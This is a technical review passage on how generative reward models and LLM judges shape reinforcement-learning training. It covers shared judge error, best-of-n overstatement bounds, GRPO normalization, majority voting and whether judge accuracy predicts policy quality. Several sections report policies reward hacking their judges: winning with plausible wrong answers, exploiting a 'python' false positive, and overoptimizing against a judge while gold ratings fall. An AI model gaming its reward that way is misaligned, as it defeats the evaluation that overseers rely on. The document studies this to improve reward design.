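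### Why can't agreement reveal shared error?

Judgments that vary little may still be unreliable. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), panels of 16 votes, which differed in model or in prompt, predicted the results of real A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users. The panels agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the test outcomes.

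Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that agreement among judges cannot settle the matter. Take any set of scores, and let *h* be any amount that differs between answers and averages zero. Now suppose the true quality of each answer is higher by *h* and the shared error lower by *h*:

$$(q + h) + (c - h) + u_j = q + c + u_j$$

A real difference in quality and a bias shared by every judgment can produce the same scores, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish them. For example, if all 32 judgments give a long answer 9 and a short one 7, the long answer may be better by 2 points, or both may deserve 8, with a shared preference for length adding a point to the long answer and taking a point from the short one.

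Disagreement between judges has an exact meaning in this setting. Afrin and Shihab measure it as the average squared distance between the individual scores and their mean. If the judges have the same overall bias on each query, its expected value is

$$\frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

which does not contain *c* at all. A developer can therefore use the spread of a GRM's judgments to estimate how much noise remains, and so whether more samples are worthwhile. The spread gives no information about the error that will be left afterwards.

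Measuring that error requires an outside standard, often a stronger judge, which may have errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that if this standard has random errors with variance τ², the estimated shared variance of every judge under test rises by τ². In a simulation with a true value of 0.625, the estimate rose to 1.626 when τ² was 1. Using two standards with independent errors solves the problem, because the covariance between the two sets of measured errors contains only the judges' own error. With two standards, the estimates stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

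Independent standards are hard to find for open-ended requests. Afrin and Shihab found that the rankings of two reward models from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Errors that the standard shares with the judges are a worse problem, because checking the judges against the standard doesn't reveal them.

### What does a search for high scores do with the remaining error?

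A developer who picks the best of *n* answers by average score tends to pick one that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect under one main assumption, that the errors of the average score have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance *v*. For normal errors, *v* can be the Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*k* of the first formula. Apart from any bias common to all answers to the query, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer is at most

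$$\sqrt{2v \log n}$$

The proof starts from the fact that the chosen answer's error cannot exceed the largest of the *n* errors, $z_1, \dots, z_n$. For any positive number λ,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i z_i\big] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_i}\big] \le \frac{\log n}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log *n* / *v*), and substituting that value gives the bound. The chosen answer has the highest score, so its quality falls short of the truly best answer's by at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors. On average, that gap is at most twice the bound.

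With the standard deviations from the worked example, the first bound for the best of 32 answers is 4.75 points with one judgment per answer, 2.98 with eight and 2.72 with 32. Unlimited judgments would lower it only to 2.63. With 32 judgments per answer, searching 1,000 answers instead of 32 raises the bound from 2.72 to 3.85. The bound keeps rising slowly and without limit as more answers are searched, while extra judgments soon stop lowering it much.

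These bounds are worst cases. When Afrin and Shihab simulated normal errors in 120 settings, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the lost quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The theorem limits only how far quality falls short of the best answer available. It doesn't predict that quality will fall as the search widens, as happened in the overoptimization experiments of Gao and colleagues.

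Reinforcement learning makes the assumption harder to satisfy. The proof extends to answers that depend on earlier scores, as long as the errors average zero and have light tails given everything that came before. But a policy that finds a shared weakness will produce more answers that exploit it, which raises the average error of its answers above zero. Afrin and Shihab state that their guarantee does not cover this case.

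### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab's experiments used scalar reward models as judges and combined several different models rather than several samples from one. In their first multi-family test, two small language models wrote up to 32 answers per prompt. Averaging four judges instead of using one cut the overstatement of the chosen answer's score from 1.19 to 0.80 for one writer and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality, measured by a separate reward model, fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes. The panels also differed in which models they contained, so panel size may not be the only cause of these changes.

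A second test removed that confound by trying all 31 combinations of five judges on the same answers. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school arithmetic problems, and a program could check the results. Afrin and Shihab kept 120 problems for the final comparison. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from all five judges gave a correct answer for 10.0% of them, about 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Overstatement also fell clearly. But a perfect judge would have found a correct answer for 36.7% of the problems, so the five-judge average still missed most of the problems where a correct answer was available.

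Afrin and Shihab tried several alternatives to the plain average, including taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and weighting judges by their measured errors. None reliably picked better answers. However, the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers for comparing the methods.

They also derived a certificate that uses a sample of checked answers to guarantee a limit on the error. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the scale's full range in any of the 855 cases they computed. They estimated that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs, so shared error is hard to bound even where a program can check every answer.

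Their only experiment that trained a policy was a small pilot with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One arm trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the prompts where the judges disagreed most, and the other used randomly chosen prompts. Over three training runs, a separate judge scored the first arm higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, an average gain of 0.023 with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The pilot therefore doesn't establish whether training on high-disagreement prompts helps. In both arms, the judges' average determined which answers were preferred, so any error the judges shared entered the training data.

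## Does the number of samples change what a policy learns?

If the reward is the plain average of *k* scores, changing *k* should not change what the policy ends up learning. A larger *k* makes training steadier or faster, but the optimal policy stays the same and still reflects the GRM's consistent errors. This conclusion is derived rather than measured, and it does not hold for some of the ways real systems turn scores into updates.

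### Why a plain average leaves the optimum unchanged

Let μ(*y*) be the average score a GRM would give answer *y* over unlimited judgments, which is the answer's true quality plus the shared error. The mean of *k* judgments has the expected value μ(*y*) whether *k* is 1 or 32. Suppose training maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty of weight β that keeps the policy π near a reference model:

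$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\mu(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy that maximizes this is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\mu(y)/\beta}$$

and *k* appears in neither expression. If the GRM overrates long answers by a point, that point is in μ for every *k*.

The same reasoning applies to each training step. The noise averages to zero for every answer, so it adds nothing to the expected update, as *On Training in Imagination* (2026) states for the basic algorithm, REINFORCE. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, only rescales that update, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The scatter of the updates does change with *k*. In *Instruction-Conditioned Motion Control for Robotic Arms* (2026), the reward for an instruction was the average result of five programs sampled from it. Of 640 instructions, 302 had both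 successes and failures among the five, so using a single program would have given each of those 302 a reward different from its five-program average.

Under GRPO, DeepSeek's summed scores work like averages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Dr. GRPO skips this division, so summing 32 judgments would act like averaging them with a KL penalty 32 times weaker.

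### What the extra judgments buy

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, give a formula for the chance that GRPO moves an answer in the right direction. For an answer one standard deviation better than its group's mean, with independent normal errors, it is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, G the group size and SNR the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the error. Take a noise of 1.5 points, a shared error of 1 point and a spread in quality of 1 point, all as standard deviations. In a group of eight, one judgment per answer gives the right direction 72% of the time, eight give it 83% of the time and 32 give it 85%. The limit is 86%. In the other 14% of cases the GRM consistently misjudges the answer, and more judgments only make the wrong update more dependable.

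Averaging repeated judgments also leaves some apparent noise. Zheng and colleagues reworded 60 travel plans in 55 ways each without changing their content, and had three language models score them. For medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers, the scores had a variance of 1.10 across rewordings and 0.42 across exact repeats. The policy controls an answer's wording, and all *k* judgments are based on that same wording, so averaging them can remove only the variation between repeats.

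The closest test of the derivation is *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, in which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer Reddit requests for film, book and music recommendations. Each request had replies from several people. The existing method scored eight generated lists against one randomly chosen reply, and the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages, so each reply is a noisy judgment of the lists, much like one sample from a GRM. Averaging the existing method's updates over all the replies raised recall, the share of people's suggestions that a list contains, by 0.93 points after the same number of steps.

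The main method pools the replies and rewards any title that appears in at least one. It needed 25 to 53% as many steps to match what the old method reached in 2,000 steps. When both methods trained until neither improved, the final difference was 0.14 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for a 9-billion-parameter model, both within chance. These results fit the prediction that pooling reaches the same end point sooner. The 4-billion-parameter model finished 0.83 points ahead with pooling, but pooling differs from averaging because a title in one reply counts as much as a title in all of them.

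Faster learning per step is not necessarily cheaper learning, because a developer could spend the same computation on judging more answers. If an answer costs *a* to write and *c* to judge once, the variance of the update for a given budget is smallest at about

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{a}{c} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{\text{Var}(\mu)}}$$

where Var(*u*) is the sampling noise and Var(μ) the spread of long-run scores within a group. (This is also a derivation, for updates without GRPO's division.) In the example above, Var(*u*) is 2.25 and Var(μ) is 2, so if writing and judging cost the same, one judgment per answer is best. Thirty-two would be best only if an answer cost about 900 times as much as a judgment.

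The formula assumes that the noise on each answer is independent. In Li and colleagues' data, a single reply contained the scores for all eight lists, so adding lists could not average out the noise, and doubling them to 16 did not help. DeepSeek's GRM also writes one set of principles for a whole group of answers, so it may need more judgments than the formula gives.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

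GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which includes the noise. Suppose the long-run scores for the answers have a standard deviation of 2 points on one query and 0.5 points on another, with a noise of 1.5 on both. An answer one point above its group's mean gets roughly these advantages:

| Judgments | Answers differ widely (2 points) | Answers differ little (0.5 points) |
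|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 1.37 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.77 |
| no limit | 0.50 | 2.00 |

A point on the second query counts 1.6 times as much as a point on the first with one judgment, and 3.6 times as much with 32. More judgments therefore shift training towards queries on which the answers barely differ. If those small differences come mostly from shared error, such as a bias towards headings, the policy learns that error almost three times as fast. The shift also changes the optimum whenever the policy has to trade one query off against another or against the KL penalty.

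Li and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one list contains a title that one person out of 40 named, and no other list scores anything. GRPO's per-group division then gives that single vote the same advantage as a title that all 40 named. In one run without a control on list length, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. A similar run on another model, with the length control, was stable. Li and colleagues also averaged over one, two, four or all of the replies. When they scaled rewards over the whole batch, recall rose with the share of noise removed, by 1.4 points in total, but this trend disappeared with GRPO's per-group division.

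Research on noisy pass/fail rewards disagrees about the end point. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a checker that makes random mistakes, using

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

In their model of GRPO, the gap in expected advantage between correct and incorrect answers is *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with a perfect checker, but more slowly. If *J* is negative, training makes the policy worse. In their Python programming experiments, training also switched from improving the policy to making it worse when *J* fell below 0.

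*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with the KL penalty, random mistakes leave the policy with a strictly lower success rate, however long it trains. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, points out that this does not conflict with Rad and colleagues' recovery result, which holds without a penalty.

The two results imply that under GRPO with a KL penalty, more verdicts should raise the end point. Suppose a checker errs 20% of the time in each direction, independently for each verdict, and half the answers are correct. With one verdict, *J* is 0.6 and σ is 0.5, so *J*/σ is 1.2, compared with 2.0 for a perfect checker. Averaging more verdicts leaves *J* at 0.6 but shrinks σ, so *J*/σ rises to 1.81 with eight verdicts and 1.95 with 32. The policy then settles almost where it would with a perfect checker. Dr. GRPO does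 not divide by σ, so its signal is *J* alone, which stays at 0.6 for every *k*.

Drawing more samples helps only with mistakes that change from one verdict to the next. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied wrong reference answers, which cause the same mistake every time a program checks against them. Accuracy fell steadily as their share rose, with no safe level. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce its errors.

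### Scores that depend on the other answers

The derivation also assumed that an answer's score depends on that answer alone, but DeepSeek's GRM reads all the answers in one prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO then optimizes a different objective. In a group of eight, the expected update credits an answer with its own reward minus one seventh of whatever it adds to the rewards of the other seven. So an answer gains by lowering the others' scores, for instance by confidently calling a common approach a mistake. Averaging more judgments measures this effect more precisely but does not remove it.

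Gao and colleagues tested diversity rewards rather than judge models. On a set of opinion questions, GRPO with two answers per question drove a 9-billion-parameter policy to the majority view and left it further from the distribution of human opinion than before training. Their correction credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward. With a judge that reads the whole group, the correction takes one extra judge call per answer.

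### Majority votes can strengthen a bias

A majority vote is not an average, and its expected value changes with *k*. Suppose a pairwise judge prefers the worse of two answers 55% of the time, independently in each judgment. By the formula of the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) sets out, the majority of 31 votes prefers the worse answer with probability

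$$\sum_{j=16}^{31} \binom{31}{j}\, 0.55^{\,j}\, 0.45^{\,31-j} \approx 0.71$$

If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the worse answer's expected lead grows from 0.10 to 0.42.

Majority voting can also change which answer earns the most reward on average. Suppose answer X beats every rival in 55% of judgments, while answer Y beats half of its rivals in 90% and the other half in 40%. With one vote per match, Y wins 65% of its matches and X wins 55%. With 31 votes, X wins 71% and Y wins only 56%. Using the share of votes as the reward avoids this, because the expected share is the same for any number of votes.

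Voting may also make a bias easier for a policy to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing "python", and the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit another false positive that occurred only half the time. A majority of 31 votes would turn an error that occurs in 60% of judgments into one that occurs in 87% of rewards. That might be often enough for a policy to learn to exploit it, though this is again a calculation, not an experimental result.

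Real judges' verdicts usually vary less across samples than these examples assume, as Yang and colleagues found with Qwen3 judges. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to emulate individual voters, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of them. If a judge always gives the same verdict, averaging and voting both leave the reward unchanged.

Such amplification can go wrong in training when a method treats the policy's most common answer as correct and rewards the policy for matching it. Majority voting of this kind can help on small sets of problems, but Gupta and Joshi cite one run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights the votes by the model's confidence and splits the answers into subgroups with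 separate labels. This method beat plain voting in 15 of 16 comparisons, but it still has no outside check on the labels.

### Ties and finer scores

The policy learns nothing from a group of tied answers, just as the GRM learned nothing in its own training from a group of equally rewarded judgments. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a more general version, in which training slows down when the reward barely varies across the policy's answers. Averaging helps when the tie is an accident of sampling. In Li and colleagues' film data, 55% of the comparisons had no signal when one reply was the standard, compared with 12.4% when all the replies were. Accidental ties slow training without changing the optimum, but if answers tie in every judgment, the policy never learns which is better.

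*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how the form of a judgment affects ties and the resulting policy. The judges scored answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics. In the standard protocol, the judge took one criterion at a time, wrote a critique and then gave a true or false verdict. The variants used a rating from 0 to 10, left out the critique, put it after the verdict, or covered all the criteria in one call. For each protocol, the researchers used GRPO with eight answers per query to train two policies, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each policy once with a 3-billion-parameter judge and once with the stronger gpt-oss-20b. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded the policies on four test sets, giving 16 comparisons for each change of protocol.

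Ratings gave tied scores to fewer pairs of answers than true/false verdicts did in all eight training settings, and led to better policies in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings. With the weaker judge, they did so in only three of eight.

The other protocols used true/false verdicts. This table covers the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and its tie rates come from the first 80 training steps. The other benchmark is ResearchQA for science and HealthBench for medicine.

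| Judge and subject | Protocol | Tied pairs | Groups with all eight tied | Score on held-out questions | Score on other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, science | critique, then verdict | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.516 | 0.558 |
| 3B, science | verdict only | 38.5% | 10.3% | 0.516 | 0.553 |
| 3B, science | verdict, then critique | 33.6% | 5.9% | 0.528 | 0.572 |
| 3B, science | all criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.494 | 0.547 |
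| gpt-oss-20b, medicine | critique, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.321 | 0.261 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medicine | verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.323 | 0.262 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medicine | verdict, then critique | 36.2% | 8.4% | 0.325 | 0.261 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medicine | all criteria in one call | 35.9% | 6.9% | 0.323 | 0.256 |

Putting all the criteria in one call more than doubled the 3B judge's ties and produced a worse policy. It also made the judge more lenient and less accurate, so the ties may not be what hurt the policy. When gpt-oss-20b wrote no critique, ties doubled and well over a third of the groups gave no signal, yet the policy came out the same. The derivation predicts this result if training runs long enough to make up for the groups that gave no signal.

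Putting the critique after the verdict gave the best policy, or tied for it, in 12 of the 16 comparisons. These included all eight with the 3B judge, even though this order produced more ties than putting the critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's faulty critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. DeepSeek's GRM writes its critique first, but unlike these judges, it was trained to do so.

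These experiments sampled each verdict only once. Averaging eight true/false verdicts would give nine possible values per criterion, which should reduce ties much as ratings did. But the gains from ratings were small, usually 0.005 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The meta reward model as a second target

With DeepSeek's meta reward model, only the better-rated half of the judgments counts toward the reward, so as *k* grows the reward approaches the average score within that half. With one judgment there is nothing to filter, and the expected reward is the ordinary average μ. Going from one judgment to many therefore changes the target the policy is optimized toward.

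The meta model also gives the policy a second way to earn reward. Suppose the GRM gives an answer 9 in half of its judgments and 5 in the other half, for an average of 7. The reward is 9 if the meta model rates the favourable judgments higher, and 5 if it rates the critical ones higher. A policy could thus gain up to two points over the average, without changing any of the GRM's scores, by writing answers whose favourable critiques get high ratings. The GRM writes the critiques, but an answer can supply material for them, such as a neat list of checks that a critique can cite as evidence of care.

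The meta model learned from judgments of answers in ordinary preference datasets, but a policy late in training produces answers unlike those. Gupta and Joshi report that one fixed model for scoring reasoning steps lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. Outside training, another checker's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Neither system rated critiques, so this evidence is indirect.

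The meta model may be harder to fool than the GRM it filters because it outputs only a score. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, simple patterns fooled checkers that write out their verdicts in up to 77.9% of cases, while checkers that only output a score stayed robust. A policy trained in the same study exploited the checkers that write verdicts but not the ones that only output a score. This advantage does not help, however, when every judgment the meta model filters makes the same mistake.

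## Does a judge with higher benchmark accuracy train a better policy?

A much more accurate judge usually trains a better policy, but a lead of a few points predicts very little. In the closest experiment on generative judges, the less accurate judges usually trained the better policies. The gain for DeepSeek's GRM is in this small range, since 32 judgments and the meta reward model together raise its overall score by 2.9 points over one greedy judgment.

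### Judges that reason before they answer

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that experiment, which used creative writing as its task. As a gold standard, the team trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. This gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, which the team used to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A small judge's accuracy is the share of human-written pairs on which it agrees with the gold judge.

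Each size of judge came in two versions, one that wrote out its reasoning before naming the better story and one that named it directly. The reasoning version was more accurate at every size. Majority votes over 5 or 16 reasoning judgments raised accuracy a little further, but the team used only one judgment per story order when training policies, to save computation.

The policies were trained with online DPO. At each step the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely and the other less likely. The judge reads each pair in both orders, and the program drops the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. Since the policy writes new stories at every step, the judge soon has to compare stories quite unlike the Reddit ones. Every ten steps the team saved some of the policy's stories and computed Elo ratings from the gold judge's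 comparisons of them.

This table shows how far the best rating under a direct judge exceeded the best rating under a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the direct judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
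| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for its lead excludes zero. Its average lead is 126 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Each setting had only one training run per judge, so the intervals cover uncertainty in the ratings but not variation between training runs.

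A second comparison used a single 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, saved at different points in its training. The version saved after 250 steps trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, although it agreed with the gold judge on fewer pairs (79.2% versus 82.3%).

A much larger difference in accuracy did help at first. Before any training as a judge, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the gold judge on 60.0% of pairs, and the policy it trained peaked at 542 Elo. After training, it agreed on 83.2%, and its policy peaked at 803. But that policy then overoptimized. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Across the eight settings, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, and those trained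 by direct judges lost 60.

### How can the less accurate judge be the better teacher?

Raychev and colleagues offer a partial explanation from the DPO formula. For one pair of stories, let Δ measure how strongly the policy favours the better story over the worse one, in log probabilities and relative to a fixed reference model. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it swaps the two. The gradients of these losses differ by

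$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{swapped}} - \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{correct}} = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta$$

so the damage from a wrong label depends on the pair. Accuracy counts every mistake equally. If a judge's mistakes are scattered over unrelated stories, the resulting pushes partly cancel. If it overrates every story with a certain kind of opening, the pushes all go the same way. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore train very different policies. The formula doesn't explain why the reasoning judges in particular should make the more harmful mistakes, and the team did not have the data to measure this.

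There are also reasons to doubt the reversal itself. The team trained the direct judges to imitate the labels and the reasoning judges with GRPO, so the training method, rather than the reasoning, could be responsible. Like the winning judges, the gold judge is a learned model from the Qwen3 family that answers directly. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of their original models when the stories become unfamiliar. If so, the gold judge and the direct judges would share some preferences, which would account for part of the direct judges' measured advantage.

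A small follow-up gives this doubt some weight. A different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared the best policies from two of the settings on 40 prompts each. The policies from direct judges won 42 of the 80 comparisons, which Raychev and colleagues call inconclusive. It looks worse than inconclusive for the main result, because the Elo leads in those two settings, 135 and 269 points, imply about 60 wins, and even the lower ends of their intervals imply about 50. Either the second judge's verdicts were very noisy, or most of the lead appears only when the gold judge does the scoring. The winning policies were also repetitive. In the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line.

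In these runs, accuracy on human-written stories did not identify which judge would train the better policy. Judge size was a better guide. In a fit to the 16 training runs in the table's eight settings, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points for policies trained with direct judges and 116 for those trained with reasoning judges. The gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. However, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a slightly better policy than the 14-billion one.

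### How deeply can a policy fool the judge?

School mathematics doesn't need a learned gold judge, because a program can check the final answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of word problems. A frozen language model read each problem and solution, without the reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was based on the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The experiments covered 12 settings, using eight judges and the two policies.

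Wang described each judge by its AUC, the chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one, measured before training. The depth of fooling starts from the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and expresses the rise in that share as a fraction of the largest possible rise. It is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start and 1 if it accepts all of them. These are the results for the larger policy, which solved 61% of held-out problems before training:

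| Judge | AUC | Depth of fooling, steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.873 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.808 | 0.65 | 59% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.702 | 0.98 | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.697 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.97 | 43% |
| correct answers as the reward | | | 65% |

Over all 12 settings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth of fooling was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The interval is probably too narrow, because the settings share judges and policies. Policy accuracy followed AUC even more closely. In the table, a higher AUC always goes with a higher final accuracy, and the order was almost the same for the smaller policy. Its accuracy stayed at the initial 33% under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and fell to 2% under a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, which by then accepted every answer.

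However, a better judge mostly prevented drops in accuracy. Wang ran each setting two to four times, and no setting's average gain over the starting accuracy exceeded 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error with 200 test problems. Single runs gained up to 8.5 points. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were limiting its gains. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from correct answers, which could be chance, so its flat results aren't evidence against the judges.

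The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions with no trick strings. One problem asked how many pictures three children drew in total. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. A judge that doesn't work through the sum will miss this kind of mistake, and training makes such answers more common.

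Wang tested whether the gap in ability between judge and policy matters more than the judge's own ability. In one planned comparison, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy fooled the 3-billion judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5-billion policy fooled the 7-billion judge, although the gap was larger in the first case. This is evidence against the gap explanation, but 12 settings are too few to formally separate the two explanations. Judges of similar size also differed a lot. With the smaller policy, the depth of fooling was 0.37 for the 7-billion Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8-billion Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7-billion OLMo judge.

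These judges gave one probability and wrote no reasoning, so they had no sampling noise. The policies exploited only shared errors, which repeated sampling would not have removed.

### A judge that matched the answer key

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) got a much better result in mathematics with a stronger judge. Their company, FuturixAI, had turned a language model with about 26 billion parameters into what it calls a decision model, which gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question and writes no text. They asked it whether a solution's final answer was correct and averaged the probabilities over both orders of the options. They then adjusted the result with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers, so that a score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance of being correct.

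Each run trained the same policy, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, for 100 steps on competition problems, and only the reward differed. One control gave random rewards, because Qwen models sometimes improve in reinforcement learning even when the reward carries no information. Another used the answer key as a ceiling. A third based the reward on the probabilities that an ordinary language model, about the same size as the judge, gave the two options.

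| Reward | Accuracy on 500 held-out problems |
|---|---|
| no training | 72.2% |
| random | 72.8% |
| ordinary language model | 75.5% |
| decision model | 76.8% |
| answer key | 76.9% |

The policy trained with the decision model gained 4.65 points, four more than the random control and as much as the policy trained on the answer key, so a policy can learn a good deal from an imperfect judge. The decision model's AUC on the policy's own answers during training was 0.956, while the best judge in Wang's experiments reached 0.885. The tasks, policies and training recipes also differ, so AUC alone may not explain the different results.

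The two judges in the table show how a lead on a benchmark can shrink in training. On the answers in PPE, the decision model was right 73.5% of the time and the ordinary model 65.8%, a lead of 7.7 points, and their AUCs were 0.809 and 0.709. On the policy's own answers, the AUCs were 0.956 and 0.943. The resulting policies differed by 1.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Scoring an identical policy twice gave results almost a point apart. The difference was small partly because in 57% of the training groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there were no right answers to rank above wrong ones. Where exactly one of the eight was right, the decision model scored it highest 59.3% of the time and the ordinary model 52.3%.

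The decision model was less useful on problems that the policy mostly failed. Its AUC fell to 0.89, and its average score was 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. The policy gained 1.9 points with extra credit for partly correct solutions and 3.1 with the answer key, although the difference could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor did only one training run per reward, all on mathematics, and were testing their own company's model.

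### How well have benchmarks predicted training results?

The research behind these experiments goes back to 2024 and mostly concerns scalar reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced PPE, the benchmark that DeepSeek and others later used. They had nine public reward models each rank 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of rankings by ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies in 12,190 blind votes.

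Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the votes, with a correlation of 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. Four of the nine policies were no better than the model they started from. One of them was trained on rankings from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which has the highest RewardBench score in DeepSeek's comparison.

In the same study, a small lead in accuracy went with only a small difference in policy ratings. Two reward models from the Athene family scored 66.6% and 64.6% on human preferences, and the policies trained with them had Arena ratings of 1,216 and 1,209. A seven-point gap means the higher-rated policy wins about 51% of comparisons, and the intervals around the two ratings largely overlap. The gap between the best and worst of the nine policies was 44 points, or 56% of comparisons. The correlation of 0.77 is quite uncertain because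 it comes from only nine models.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reward models instead of human votes as the gold standard. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed, then used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine, which served as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy's gold reward was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and proxies with similar accuracy produced quite different policies. Accuracy on test pairs that compared a very good answer with a middling one predicted PPO results best, presumably because a policy late in training writes mostly good answers.

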